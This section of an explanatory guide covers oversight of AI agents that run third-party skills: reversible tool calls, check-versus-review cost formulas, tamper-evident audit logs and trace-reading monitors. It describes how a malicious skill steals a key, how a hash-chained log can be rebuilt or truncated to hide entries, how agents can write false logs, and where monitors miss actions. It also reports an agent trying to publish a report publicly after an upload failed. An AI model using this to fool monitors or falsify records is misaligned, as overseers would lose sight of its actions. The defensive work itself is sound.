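Accountability often works by deterrence. In *A posteriori compliance control*, Etalle and Winsborough propose enforcing policies by discouraging misuse instead of preventing it. In a hospital, for example, an employee who opens a patient's file out of curiosity risks being identified from the log and losing their job. If most staff believe that risk is real, the hospital doesn't have to block every improper access.

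Someone who publishes a malicious skill has much less to fear, because ClawHub and Skills.sh have let people publish with little or no proof of identity. A good record may identify the skill, the account behind it and the server that received the stolen data, but these may not lead to a person. A penalty deters people only if its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it exceeds what they expect to gain. For someone using a throwaway account, the most likely penalty is losing that account.

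Deterrence can still work on people the company can identify, such as contractors, employees who install unapproved skills, and established software vendors with a reputation to lose. Against anonymous authors, a later review is useful mainly for limiting the damage. The company can replace a stolen key, restore changed files or remove the skill from other machines. It has to do this quickly, whereas the threat of punishment can deter employees even if the review happens a month later.

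### Making more calls reversible

How much damage a later review can repair depends on what people can still undo. An edit to a file under version control is easy to reverse. A bank may be able to recall a payment for a short time, but a sender cannot take back an email once the recipient has read it.

Publishing can be just as final. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the call. If the report had gone online, deleting it would not have removed any copies people had already saved.

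A defender can often design a tool so that its calls are easier to reverse. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends giving agents a "propose" version of every tool that changes a system. The agent submits its change to a repository, and separate software applies it. The repository keeps a history, so people can go back to an earlier version. An email system could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a file tool could move deleted files to a folder that the agent can't empty. The agent can keep working while someone has time to notice a mistake.

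The agent must not be able to delete or alter whatever is needed to undo a call. In Chen and colleagues' example, the agent deleted the folder with the project's history, so version control on that machine would have been useless. A copy on a server would help only if the agent had no permission to delete it. The same applies to backups and to the log itself (see "Building an audit trail that can be trusted").

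Reversing a change doesn't always reverse its consequences. Suppose an agent adds a malicious line to a script that runs every night. If a reviewer finds the line before the script next runs, restoring the file is enough. After that, the script may have sent out the company's data, and restoring the file won't undo the leak.

### A rule for choosing

A simple calculation shows whether it's worth checking a call beforehand. The check pays for itself if

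*p* · *t* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *c* + *k*

The left side is the average loss the check prevents per call. The right side is the average loss from stopping harmless calls, plus the loss from running the check itself.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the call is harmful |
| *t* | Share of harmful calls that the check catches (the true-positive rate) |
| *L* | Loss if a harmful call runs |
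| *f* | Share of harmless calls that the check stops (the false-positive rate) |
| *c* | Cost of stopping one harmless call |
| *k* | Cost of running the check once |
| *r* | Share of the loss that people can still avoid after the call has run |

A later review that catches the same share of harmful calls saves at most *p* · *t* · *r* · *L* per call, and less if nobody acts on its findings in time.

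Two invented cases show how much the answer depends on *L*. In both, one call in 10,000 is harmful, the check catches 80% of harmful calls and stops 1.2% of harmless ones, and each false stop costs $5 of somebody's time. The first call is a $50,000 payment, and the second is a file edit under version control that could cause a loss of $200.

| | $50,000 payment | $200 file edit |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss prevented by the check | $4.00 | $0.016 |
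| Average cost of false stops | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Result | Check beforehand if the check costs less than $3.94 | Don't check beforehand |

For the file edit, false stops alone cost almost four times as much as the losses the check prevents. If a reviewer could avoid 90% of the loss by restoring the file, a later review would save at most 1.44 cents per edit, so it would have to cost less than that. Having a person read every edit would cost too much, but an automatic comparison or a review of a small sample might be cheap enough. For the payment, if the bank could recover only a tenth of the money, a later review would save at most 40 cents, while the check prevents $4.00 in losses.

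With these numbers, a free check before a call runs is worthwhile if the call could cause a loss of more than about $750. That threshold falls when harm is more likely. If an unfamiliar skill raised the probability of harm to one in 1,000, checking the file edit would prevent an average loss of 16 cents, while false stops would still cost 6 cents. A company could therefore check even small edits during a new skill's first weeks and relax the rule later.

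The cost of a false stop also depends on what happens next. It might be $5 if an employee has to come back and restart the job. According to Anthropic, a false stop in Auto mode usually leads to just one retry, because the agent finds another way. If the retry cost five cents, false stops would add 0.06 cents per call, and a check on the $200 edit would be worthwhile at any price below about 1.5 cents.

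The same calculation can help set how strict a check should be. Auto mode's fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless calls. With both stages, it missed 17% and wrongly stopped 0.4%. If one call in 10,000 is harmful and each false stop costs $5, using the first stage alone is better only if a harmful call would cause a loss of more than about $39,000. That might be right for payments and production databases but would be a poor choice for everyday coding.

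The formula also applies to a permission prompt, where a person is the check. If people caught only 13.6% of harmful calls, as in Anthropic's experiment, a prompt before the $50,000 payment would prevent an average loss of 68 cents instead of $4.00. People might do better if they saw fewer prompts and each one clearly showed the amount and recipient.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*, because an attacker can choose which call to misuse. A low rate in the past doesn't guarantee a low rate for payments tomorrow. The formula also uses averages, which is reasonable for hundreds of small edits but not for a loss that would bankrupt the company. A call that could cause such a loss deserves a check even if the average saving looks small. The formula also treats calls separately, although 100 payments of $500 can do as much damage as one of $50,000. A daily limit on the total amount paid would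 prevent this better than a limit per payment.

### Sorting common calls

The table applies this reasoning to an agent that uses third-party skills on the user's own computer. It assumes the project's version history is on a server where the agent can't delete it. Several entries follow Auto mode's default rules. In an unattended run, the harness should hold or refuse any call marked "ask".

| Tool call | Decision | Reason |
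|---|---|---|
| Read or search ordinary project files | Run and record | The call changes nothing |
| Edit a project file under version control | Run and record | A reviewer can restore the old version |
| Run the project's tests in a sandbox | Run and record | The sandbox limits the damage |
| Send a routine email only to people the user named | Run and record | The recipients match the request |
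| Send an email to anyone else | Ask | Nobody can recall it, and a skill may have added the address |
| Install a package that the project doesn't already list | Ask | The package can run with the user's rights |
| Run a new skill's script outside a sandbox | Ask | The command doesn't show what the script does |
| Change a production system | Ask, or let the agent propose the change | Other people may depend on the system |
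| Make a payment within the daily limit | Ask | The bank may not be able to recover the money |
| Make a payment above the daily limit | Block | The possible loss is too large to depend on one prompt |
| Delete remote data or backups | Ask if the user named the exact target, otherwise block | The deletion may be permanent |
| Search for passwords or keys that the task doesn't require | Block | The agent could use them to reach other accounts |
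| Send secrets or private files to an unapproved address | Block | Nobody can get the copies back |
| Turn off logging or change the agent's own permissions | Block | Later checks and reviews would no longer work |

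## Building an audit trail that can be trusted

Most of the everyday calls in the table above can run as long as the harness records them. Switching on a log isn't enough for an agent with third-party skills, because the harness may receive no information about what a skill's script did, and the script may be able to edit the log afterwards. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies an old security principle to agents: a system should at least reliably record any compromise it can't prevent.

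### What an auditor has to find out

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach about an action, and derive five conditions that the record must meet.

| Condition | The auditor's question | A record that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log has the time of a database query but not its text or result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log has the email that went out but not the earlier draft that a check blocked |
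| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | The rule is about recipients, and the log doesn't include them |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent but not the user or skill behind the call |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence intact? | Anyone with access to the file could have edited it |

A log that lists every tool call by name without its arguments and results covers 100% of the actions, but no one can reconstruct them from it. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the record separately from the share of necessary fields that the record keeps for each action.

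A log that contains only the calls that ran can easily leave out context. Suppose an agent drafts an email, a check blocks it, the agent rewords it and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or worked around a refusal. The harness should record refusals, retries and approvals as separate events.

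Integrity matters for all the other conditions, because an auditor working from an edited record can answer every question completely but wrongly. Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five conditions. They have no formal proof that five are enough, and they haven't yet carried out a full audit of a deployed system.

### How one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

Suppose a company requires a person to approve every email to an outside address before the agent sends it. The agent's log lists 400 emails with exact times and shows approvals for 30 of them, but it doesn't include recipients. The agent followed the rule only if the other 370 emails all went to colleagues, and an auditor can't tell that from the log. Another 4,000 entries in the same format wouldn't help. Without recipients, the auditor also can't use the log to check other rules that depend on them, such as a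 ban on sending customer data outside the company.

Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to decide whether a rule was followed, and let *R* be the set of fields that survive in the entries relevant to that rule. An auditor can decide only if *R* contains every field in *F*. If any field is missing from *R*, the result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate".

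The proof follows directly from the definition, and Nian and colleagues don't claim it is deep. The definition is slightly too strict, because if all 400 emails had approvals, the agent would have followed the rule whoever received them. But the proposition is a good reason to write down the rules and list the fields each one needs before designing the log. A missing field can come from another source. For example, the mail server's log could supply the recipients.

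This works for rules that a program can check. Extra fields can't show whether a message broke a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because that depends on what the message means.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extends the idea from single actions to claims about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". In a hypothetical case, an email has no identifier linking it to an approval, and the company has lost the approval server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao argues that the auditor should report the email as undecidable and name the missing record, rather than report a violation, because the approval may have existed.

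### What to put in each entry

To see what the fields are for, suppose Dana in accounts asks an agent to format invoice 118 and upload it to the accounting system. The agent loads a third-party skill called invoice-format, runs its script and uploads the result through an MCP server. The table describes the log entry for the script call.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Session | s-4471 | Groups the calls that belong to one task |
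| User | Dana's account | Shows on whose authority the agent acted |
| Model and harness | Exact versions | Lets an investigator find other runs of a faulty version |
| Loaded skills and their digests | invoice-format, 7c1e… | Identifies the exact files, even after an update |
| Tool and arguments | Shell: run format_invoice.py on invoice 118 | Shows exactly what the model requested |
| Result | No error, "Invoice formatted" | Shows what the model received before its next step |
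| Approval | Allowed automatically | Shows which person or rule let the call through |
| Rule version | Company rules, version 3 | Lets the auditor apply the rules in force at the time |
| Parent call | Dana's request, p-9 | Connects the call to whatever started it, such as a request or another agent's call |
| Time and sequence number | 10:02:14 UTC, entry 2 | Puts the calls in order and reveals gaps |

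Surapani and colleagues would also include the limits of what the user delegated and evidence of where the content behind the call came from. That evidence helps an investigator find out whether the agent had just read a hostile web page.

The harness has to record the digest of a skill's files when the agent loads the skill, because the files may have changed by the time someone investigates. If several skills are in the model's context, the harness can't tell which skill's text led to a call, so the log entry should list all of them. The source of a call is clearer when a command runs a file from one skill's folder.

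An audit record needs to include each tool call's arguments, but not every proposal requires them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It sets out the minimum contents of an audit record, including the agent, the user it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier that connects related events. Zhao points out that these requirements don't cover arguments such as an email's recipient. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft under a new name, but it is still unfinished and has no legal force.

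An approval is better evidence if the agent's own software didn't write it. In Zhao's constructed case, a signed-in person must approve each outside email with an attachment before the agent sends it. A separate server stores the approval, which must include the recipient and the attachment's digest. For one email, the records of the agent, the approval server and the mail gateway all match. For another, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval. That email broke the rule, even if the user meant to send it.

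The agent could also get approval for one request and then send a different one. IETF's *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), an early proposal, would create a signed record tied to the exact bytes approved and a second record with the digest of the request sent. An auditor could then compare the two.

A logger should write one entry before each call and another after it. Claude Code's PostToolUse event fires only when a call succeeds, so a log based on this event alone would omit failed and blocked calls. The log should also record each result in enough detail to check the agent's answer against it. Without the returned data, nobody could have caught the skill that made agents report zero malaria cases in Nigeria.

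### What each recording point captures

Now suppose that the invoice-format skill is malicious. The session goes as follows:

- **10:02:11** The agent reads the skill's instructions.
- **10:02:14** The agent starts the skill's script.
- **10:02:15** The script formats the invoice and also opens a file with the company's key for its payment service.
- **10:02:16** The script sends the key to an outside server over an encrypted connection.
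- **10:02:17** The script prints "Invoice formatted" and stops.
- **10:02:20** The agent uploads the invoice through the MCP server.
- **11:40:00** Somebody uses the stolen key to download the company's customer list from the payment service.

A company could record this session in at least five places.

| Recording point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness hooks | The command that started the script, its output and the upload | The script reading the key and contacting the outside server |
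| Gateway in front of the MCP servers | The upload, with its arguments and result | Everything the script did |
| Operating-system tracing | The script's process, the files it opened and its connection to the outside address | Dana's request, and whether formatting an invoice requires the key |
| Network log | The time, size and destination of the connection | The encrypted contents, and often which program sent them |
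| Payment service's log | The download at 11:40 from an unfamiliar address | How the attacker got the key |

Only the operating-system trace records both the reading of the key and the connection that followed. The trace alone doesn't prove theft, because a legitimate payment program also reads the key and contacts a server. The harness log adds the task, which was to format an invoice. *AgentSight* (2025) describes the same division between tools that trace the agent's software, which miss actions in other processes, and tools that trace system calls, which don't record an action's purpose.

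An investigator can join the two logs by matching the process that the harness started and its start time, which requires synchronized clocks. Anthropic's Claude Code can provide a more direct link by passing an identifier to each shell command. If the command starts a program that produces its own trace records, those records appear under the right tool call. A malicious script has no reason to produce trace records, so the investigator still needs the operating system's record.

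The best place to record activity depends on the kind of attack. If the skill had contained only text, the agent itself would have had to read the key and send it, and both calls would appear in the harness log. The same log would capture the extra address that Email Skill added to outgoing messages. A plugin's hooks and monitors run without a tool call, so they show up only in an operating-system trace. A remote MCP server's internal steps don't appear in any of the company's own records.

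Another option is to intercept the traffic between the agent and the model. Origin, a company that tested Claude Code's built-in logging, explains that interception is hard to maintain because of certificate checks, differing protocols and frequent updates. Someone with a few text-only skills can usually rely on the harness log. A company whose agents run third-party scripts should add operating-system tracing, or run the scripts in a sandbox that logs their file access and network connections.

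### Protecting the record from changes

Nian and colleagues grade log protection from 0 to 3. At level 0, the log is an ordinary file that anyone with write access can change without leaving a trace. Level 1 is append-only storage, where the logger can add entries but nobody can delete or reorder them. Level 2 is a hash chain, which links the entries so that later changes can be detected. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

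*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a typical hash chain. The program computes the digest of each entry as

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *e*ₙ)

where *n* is the entry's number, *e*ₙ is its contents and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the digest of the entry before it. The first entry uses a fixed starting value instead. To check the log, a program repeats the calculation from the beginning and reports the first number or digest that doesn't match.

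Suppose an intruder wants to hide the script in Dana's session and changes the second entry to describe a harmless file search. The digests in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Stored digest | Digest computed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load invoice-format | 4b1d | 4b1d |
| 2. Run format_invoice.py (now "search files") | 9e07 | c352 |
| 3. Upload invoice 118 | 71fa | 08be |

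The check fails at entry 2, where the stored digest is 9e07 but the new contents give c352. If the intruder replaces the stored digest with c352, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because its digest depends on the one before. If the intruder also replaces entry 3's digest, 71fa, with 08be, the whole chain passes. Rebuilding the chain takes a fraction of a second and requires no secret, so a hash chain offers little protection if it is stored where the agent can write. The intruder could also delete entry 3, or entries 2 and 3, and the shorter chain would still pass.

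A secret key makes rebuilding the chain harder. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a chain whose digests also depend on a key. In its tests on ten-entry logs, the check detected all 500 changes, which covered five kinds of tampering. The number of trials adds little evidence, because the method is designed to detect these changes as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. None of them removed entries from the end of the log, which even a chain with a key doesn't reveal. This key, like a key for signing entries, also has to be out of the agent's reach. If it is in a file that Dana's account can read, the malicious script can read it too.

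It's safer to send every entry to another machine as soon as the harness writes it. The sending account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. A company can also keep the log on Dana's computer and regularly copy the latest digest and entry number to outside storage. If the outside copy contains "entry 3, 71fa", the rebuilt chain fails because it ends in 08be, and the shortened chain fails because it has no third entry.

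With a copy every five minutes, an intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last copy. A digest also can't restore deleted entries. Sending the full entries solves both problems, apart from a short delay, but it puts all the log's sensitive data on a second machine.

Where to keep the outside copy depends on whom the company wants to convince. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator also controls the append-only log, others still have to trust the operator. This may be acceptable if the company is worried only about malicious skills, but if a customer disputes what the company's agent did, somebody outside the company should hold the digests. The paper proposes a blockchain, while *aiAuthZ* suggests write-protected storage or a public transparency log, which may be simpler.

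Nian and colleagues add that signing an old log protects it only from later changes, and someone may have changed it before it was signed.

### Why an intact log can still be wrong

A hash chain protects a log entry only after the harness has written it, so it can't detect an entry that was false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent Aider and then made Aider write false records. In 14 runs Aider left out one of the model's replies, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

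Records can also be misleading when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Gaps like this occurred in 19 of one model's 28 runs. Across five agents, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

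Zhao shows why the agent's log can't prove that it is complete. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and records both. In a second case, it also sends an unapproved email but leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. If the verdict is that a person approved every email, it's wrong in the second case. Signatures make no difference, because both logs have valid ones.

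The remedy is a second record, kept by a system the agent doesn't control. Dai and colleagues kept one in their sandbox that covered the processes the agent ran and its messages to and from the model. They compared this record with the agent's log to find missing and invented entries. In one test, with the rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%, and the researchers had made the alterations themselves. They also found that none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

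In Dana's session, the operating-system trace and the payment service's log can serve as second records. An IETF draft on audit architecture similarly proposes that every participant in a larger system write its own record and pass along the information needed to connect the records.

A mismatch between two records still needs investigation. In Zhao's case, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without recording it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. To help distinguish these explanations, the gateway could record which program sent each email, and the agent could have its own account.

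### Secrets, personal data and storage

A detailed log also stores secrets. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's plaintext transcripts record anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text. A malicious skill can usually read these transcripts, so it could collect passwords from sessions that ran weeks before anyone installed it.

It's best to remove secrets before writing a log entry, because editing the entry later breaks a hash chain and leaves the secret exposed until then. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or digest of an access token instead of the token itself. The mail gateway in Zhao's example does the same for attachments, so an auditor can check which file was sent without the log storing another copy. An ordinary digest doesn't hide something short, such as a phone number, because anyone can compute the digests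 of all possible numbers and compare them. Computing the digest with a secret key prevents this.

Redaction can also remove the field that a rule depends on. If the company deletes all email recipients from the log to protect their privacy, it can no longer check whether its agent sent email outside the company. It would be better to keep the recipients encrypted and let only a few auditors read them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records conflict with privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, which require companies to limit the personal data they collect, but they don't show how to resolve the conflict.

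*aiAuthZ* describes a partial solution for deleting data from a hash chain. The system stores sensitive contents encrypted and computes the chain from their digests. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted contents, keeps the rest of the entry, and records the erasure as a new entry. The chain still passes the check because the digests haven't changed. The remaining fields may still contain personal data, such as Dana's name.

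The retention period should reflect how long malicious skills go unnoticed. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, so someone who installed the omnicogg skill from ClawHub in March and learned in May that it was malicious would already have lost the earliest ones. A company can keep the full contents for a few months and the shorter entries, with skill digests, for much longer.

Storage is rarely a good reason to skip these shorter entries. If a company's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day and each entry takes one kilobyte, a year's log would be about 18 gigabytes. Adding the full results, at an average of 20 kilobytes per call, would bring it to about 383 gigabytes. For comparison, the programmer Willison (2025) had 379 megabytes of Claude Code logs on his own machine. Operating-system traces can be much larger, because one command may open hundreds of files, so it makes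 sense to limit them to processes the agent starts.

### What current products record by default

Anthropic lets users change the 30-day retention period for Claude Code's local transcripts. These files help reconstruct a session, but they have the weakness of level 0, because any program with the user's rights can edit them.

Claude Code can also send records to a company's central log through OpenTelemetry, an open standard, but someone has to turn this on, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* guide. It can export three kinds of data: totals such as cost and session counts, a record of each event, and traces that connect related steps, which are still in beta. An audit needs at least the event records. Each has a session identifier and a sequence number, and those for tool decisions show whether the user approved the call or the software approved it automatically.

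According to Niemi, writing for the log-software company Elastic, the exported records leave out prompts and tool arguments unless an administrator turns on two further settings. With only export on, the central log would record that Dana's agent ran a shell command but not which one, so nobody could use the log to check a rule about permitted commands.

Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, includes these details automatically once an administrator has set up the export. Anthropic offers this feature only on its Team and Enterprise plans, according to its *Monitoring* guide for Cowork. Recent versions also record the permission mode and the verdict of the classifier that reviews calls in Auto mode. If the classifier can't finish its check, Cowork refuses the call and records the verdict as "unavailable".

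*Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes similar events for OpenAI's coding agent. Codex records whether each call was approved, denied or aborted, and whether the decision came from the user or the settings. The record of the result links back to that decision. Codex leaves out the text of prompts by default.

In all these products, the agent's own software produces the records, so a company still needs a second source to check them against. A company that wants its log to include the digest of every loaded skill will probably have to add it with its own hook.

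### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In July 2026, the EU adopted a delay to this requirement. It now applies from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in the products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants is probably high-risk, while one that formats invoices probably isn't.

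Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could meet the requirement and still be unable to show that a person approved a given email. As of September 2026, a more detailed international standard for AI logging had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

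## Reading the record and acting on what it shows

Dana's session produced only a few log entries, and anyone who read them alongside the operating-system trace would soon notice that an invoice script had opened the payment key. A company whose agents run thousands of sessions a day can't have people review them all, so software has to pick out the ones that need a person's attention. The software can apply fixed rules, compare a session with what is normal or intended, trace how data moved between steps, or use a language model to assess the session.

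### Rules for single entries and for sequences

The simplest rules check one entry at a time. A company might flag every email to an outside address, or every session that loaded a skill whose digest isn't on the approved list. These rules take almost no compute to run, and an auditor can always explain why one raised an alarm. However, they share a weakness with pattern-based scanners. Attackers can get past them by disguising an action, as Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) point out in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*.

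A sequence rule raises an alarm only if the current entry and an earlier one in the same session both match. One example from the paper is sensitive data entering the agent's context, followed by a call that sends data out. For Dana's session, a rule could flag any process that opens a secrets file and then contacts an unapproved address, both of which the script did within about a second.

This rule needs the operating-system trace, because the harness recorded neither event. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that runs the agent in a small virtual machine and applies rules to system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The tool can therefore detect a helper script's actions even if the agent's own record omits them.

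A broad sequence rule would stop a lot of legitimate work if it ran before each call. If it runs afterwards, a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time, so an auditor can use broader rules. Some of them should cover more than one session, since a skill could copy a password into a file on Monday and send the file on Thursday.

### Comparing a session with usual or intended behaviour

Months of use show how a skill normally behaves. If invoice-format has always opened one invoice, written one file and stayed off the network, a session in which it contacts a server is unusual, even if no rule covers it. TraceAegis builds templates from past runs and checks new runs against them. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), it reached an F1 score above 0.94, but someone has to prepare labelled templates for each kind of task. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and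 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) Another detector in the same comparison, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, flagged 66.7% of harmless traces.

Companies have had similar trouble with software that looks for employees misusing their access. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) write in *Rising From the Ashes* that people's normal behaviour keeps shifting, and that detectors still produce far more false alarms than analysts can review. Skills add another problem, because theft is part of the usual behaviour of a skill that has been stealing data since it was installed.

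A company can avoid that problem by comparing a session with what the agent is supposed to do. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) build an "intent profile" from a company's policies, the agent's role and its configuration. The profile covers the agent's purpose, its permitted tasks, tools and data, and what it must not do. For example, an agent for analysing security threats may examine a hostile prompt, while a travel-planning agent has no reason to follow one.

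The researchers tested this on more than 10,000 finished runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. They measured the chance that the reviewing software gave a randomly chosen harmful run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The chance was 94.9% with the profile, 89.7% with the agent's raw configuration and 84.3% with no context. AlignmentCheck, an existing tool that checks whether an agent still serves the user's request, reached 90.9%. These figures measure how well the software ranks runs, so a company can't use them to predict how many false alarms to expect at a given setting.

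The same approach should work for individual skills, although the study covered whole agents. The profile for invoice-format might allow it only to read the invoice it was given and write a formatted copy. The company should write the profile itself, because a malicious skill author could describe a purpose broad enough to cover the attack.

### Finding out which step depended on which

A log lists calls in the order they happened, which can hide how they relate. Suppose an agent exports a customer list in step 3, makes dozens of unrelated calls, and attaches the exported file to an email in step 40. An investigator needs to see that the attachment in step 40 came from the export in step 3.

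*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds such links from ordinary logs. The system extracts identifiers, file names, paths and web addresses from each call's result. If one of these appears in a later call's arguments, the system records an exact link. If the two calls only share values or search terms, it records a possible link. A language model can then propose corrections, but the system rejects any that contradict the order of events. An investigator can see which links are exact and which are inferred.

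With these links, an investigator can trace the suspicious email back to the source of its attachment, or trace a malicious skill forward to everything its output reached. Ciocarlie and colleagues describe tracing operating-system records in the same two directions. AgentTrails is still a prototype, and it works only from what the log contains. Its developers have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten traces and call the first results promising, but they haven't published an accuracy figure.

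### How well a language model reads traces

A language model can judge cases that no rule describes, but using one to read every action takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues therefore use rules to choose which actions the model examines. The model receives the task, the agent's most recent records and the rules that matched, and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the run.

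A language model also writes the rules. It starts with a single rule that selects every action able to change something or send information out. In each round, it reviews examples of missed attacks and false alarms, then proposes new rules and new instructions for the audits. The researchers keep a revision only if it raises

*J* = TPR − FPR − 0.1 · *C* / *C*₀

where TPR and FPR are the shares of harmful and harmless runs flagged, *C* is the average number of tokens per run and *C*₀ is that number at the start. All five rounds of revision passed this test.

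For the main test, the researchers replayed recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which agents use a shell, files, a browser and a chat program. They kept only runs where an automatic check and a language model agreed on whether harm had occurred. The test set had 149 of these runs, 81 harmful and 68 harmless, from tasks not used for tuning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the rules and also served as the auditor.

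| Method | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Audit selected actions, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Audit selected actions, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens than a full audit and caught 59 harmful runs, compared with the full audit's 66. Before tuning, it examined almost three times as many actions but caught only about half as many harmful runs, so what the auditor looks for seems to matter more than how much it reads.

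The full audit caught ten harmful runs that the tuned system missed. In five, the rules skipped the decisive action: an upgrade of a software component, a Python call that wasn't on the keyword list, a final report that no rule covered, and two clicks in a browser. The benchmark recorded each click as an element number, without the button's text, so no rule could have recognized it. In the other five, the auditor examined the right actions but judged them too mildly. Judging by the totals, the tuned system also caught three runs that the full audit missed, so part of the gap between 72.8% and 81.5% may be due to chance.

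The detection rates also count refusals as alarms. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes refused to process an audit request because the trace contained harmful material. In one case, the trigger was the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 rested only on a refusal. Without refusal-only detections, the tuned system's detection rate would be at least 55.6%, and the full audit's at least 64.2%. These are minimums because the audit stopped at each refusal and might have found something if it had continued.

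The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. On a separate validation set, the tuned system flagged 8 of 33 harmless runs (24.2%), compared with 4 of 68 (5.9%) in the main test. In five of those eight runs, three merely suspicious actions added up to an alarm. With samples this small, a company that installed the system could see either rate, or one outside that range.

Zhang and colleagues designed the system to judge an action before it runs, so it can block the action and stop the agent. The benchmark runs were recordings, so the system couldn't block anything, and the figures measure only how well it reads a trace up to a given point. A reviewer of a finished session also sees the action's result and everything that followed, but the study doesn't show how much that would help. The harm in the benchmark came from malicious requests and careless work, not from third-party skills.

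The researchers also ran two simulated multi-agent systems in which an attacker tried to obtain a secret key or destroy a data store. In each, the auditor caught all ten attacks and raised no alarms on ten harmless runs. But the harmless runs contained few actions that looked sensitive, and in one simulation the rules selected nothing from them, so these results are weak evidence about how often the auditor would raise false alarms in ordinary work.

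### The daily load of alarms

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and five of them are harmful. The table applies the main test's rates to those sessions and assumes a person needs five minutes to check each alarm.

| | Audit every action | Audit selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions found | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| False alarms | 1,179 | 590 |
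| Tokens | 478 million | 146 million |
| Time to check all alarms | 99 hours | 49 hours |

Because harmful sessions are rare, only about one in 160 alarms from the cheaper method would be correct. Checking every alarm would take six people working full days. At the validation set's false-alarm rate of 24.2%, there would be about 2,420 false alarms, and the company would need more than 25 people to check the alarms.

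Real traffic may be easier to judge than the benchmark's runs. The benchmark's tasks include simulated colleagues who press the agent to do unsafe things, so even its harmless runs may look more suspicious than a normal day's work. The company should measure the false-alarm rate on a week of its own sessions before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

### What a second review or a sample changes

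Suppose a second reviewer, such as another language model, keeps 90% of the correct alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones. The company would then find 3.3 harmful sessions a day among 59 false alarms, and one person could check them in just over five hours. These percentages are invented, and the second reviewer will dismiss far fewer false alarms if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as many pairs of scanners do.

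Raising the alarm threshold is unlikely to do the same job. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from existing monitors on two benchmarks. Depending on the test, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs, which had much the same risk scores as the harmful ones. The researchers trained a separate program to rank the alarms, using a small set of runs already known to be safe. Its ranking had an average precision of 0.64, where a random order would score about 0.5. This is a modest improvement, and the program only changes the order in which people check alarms.

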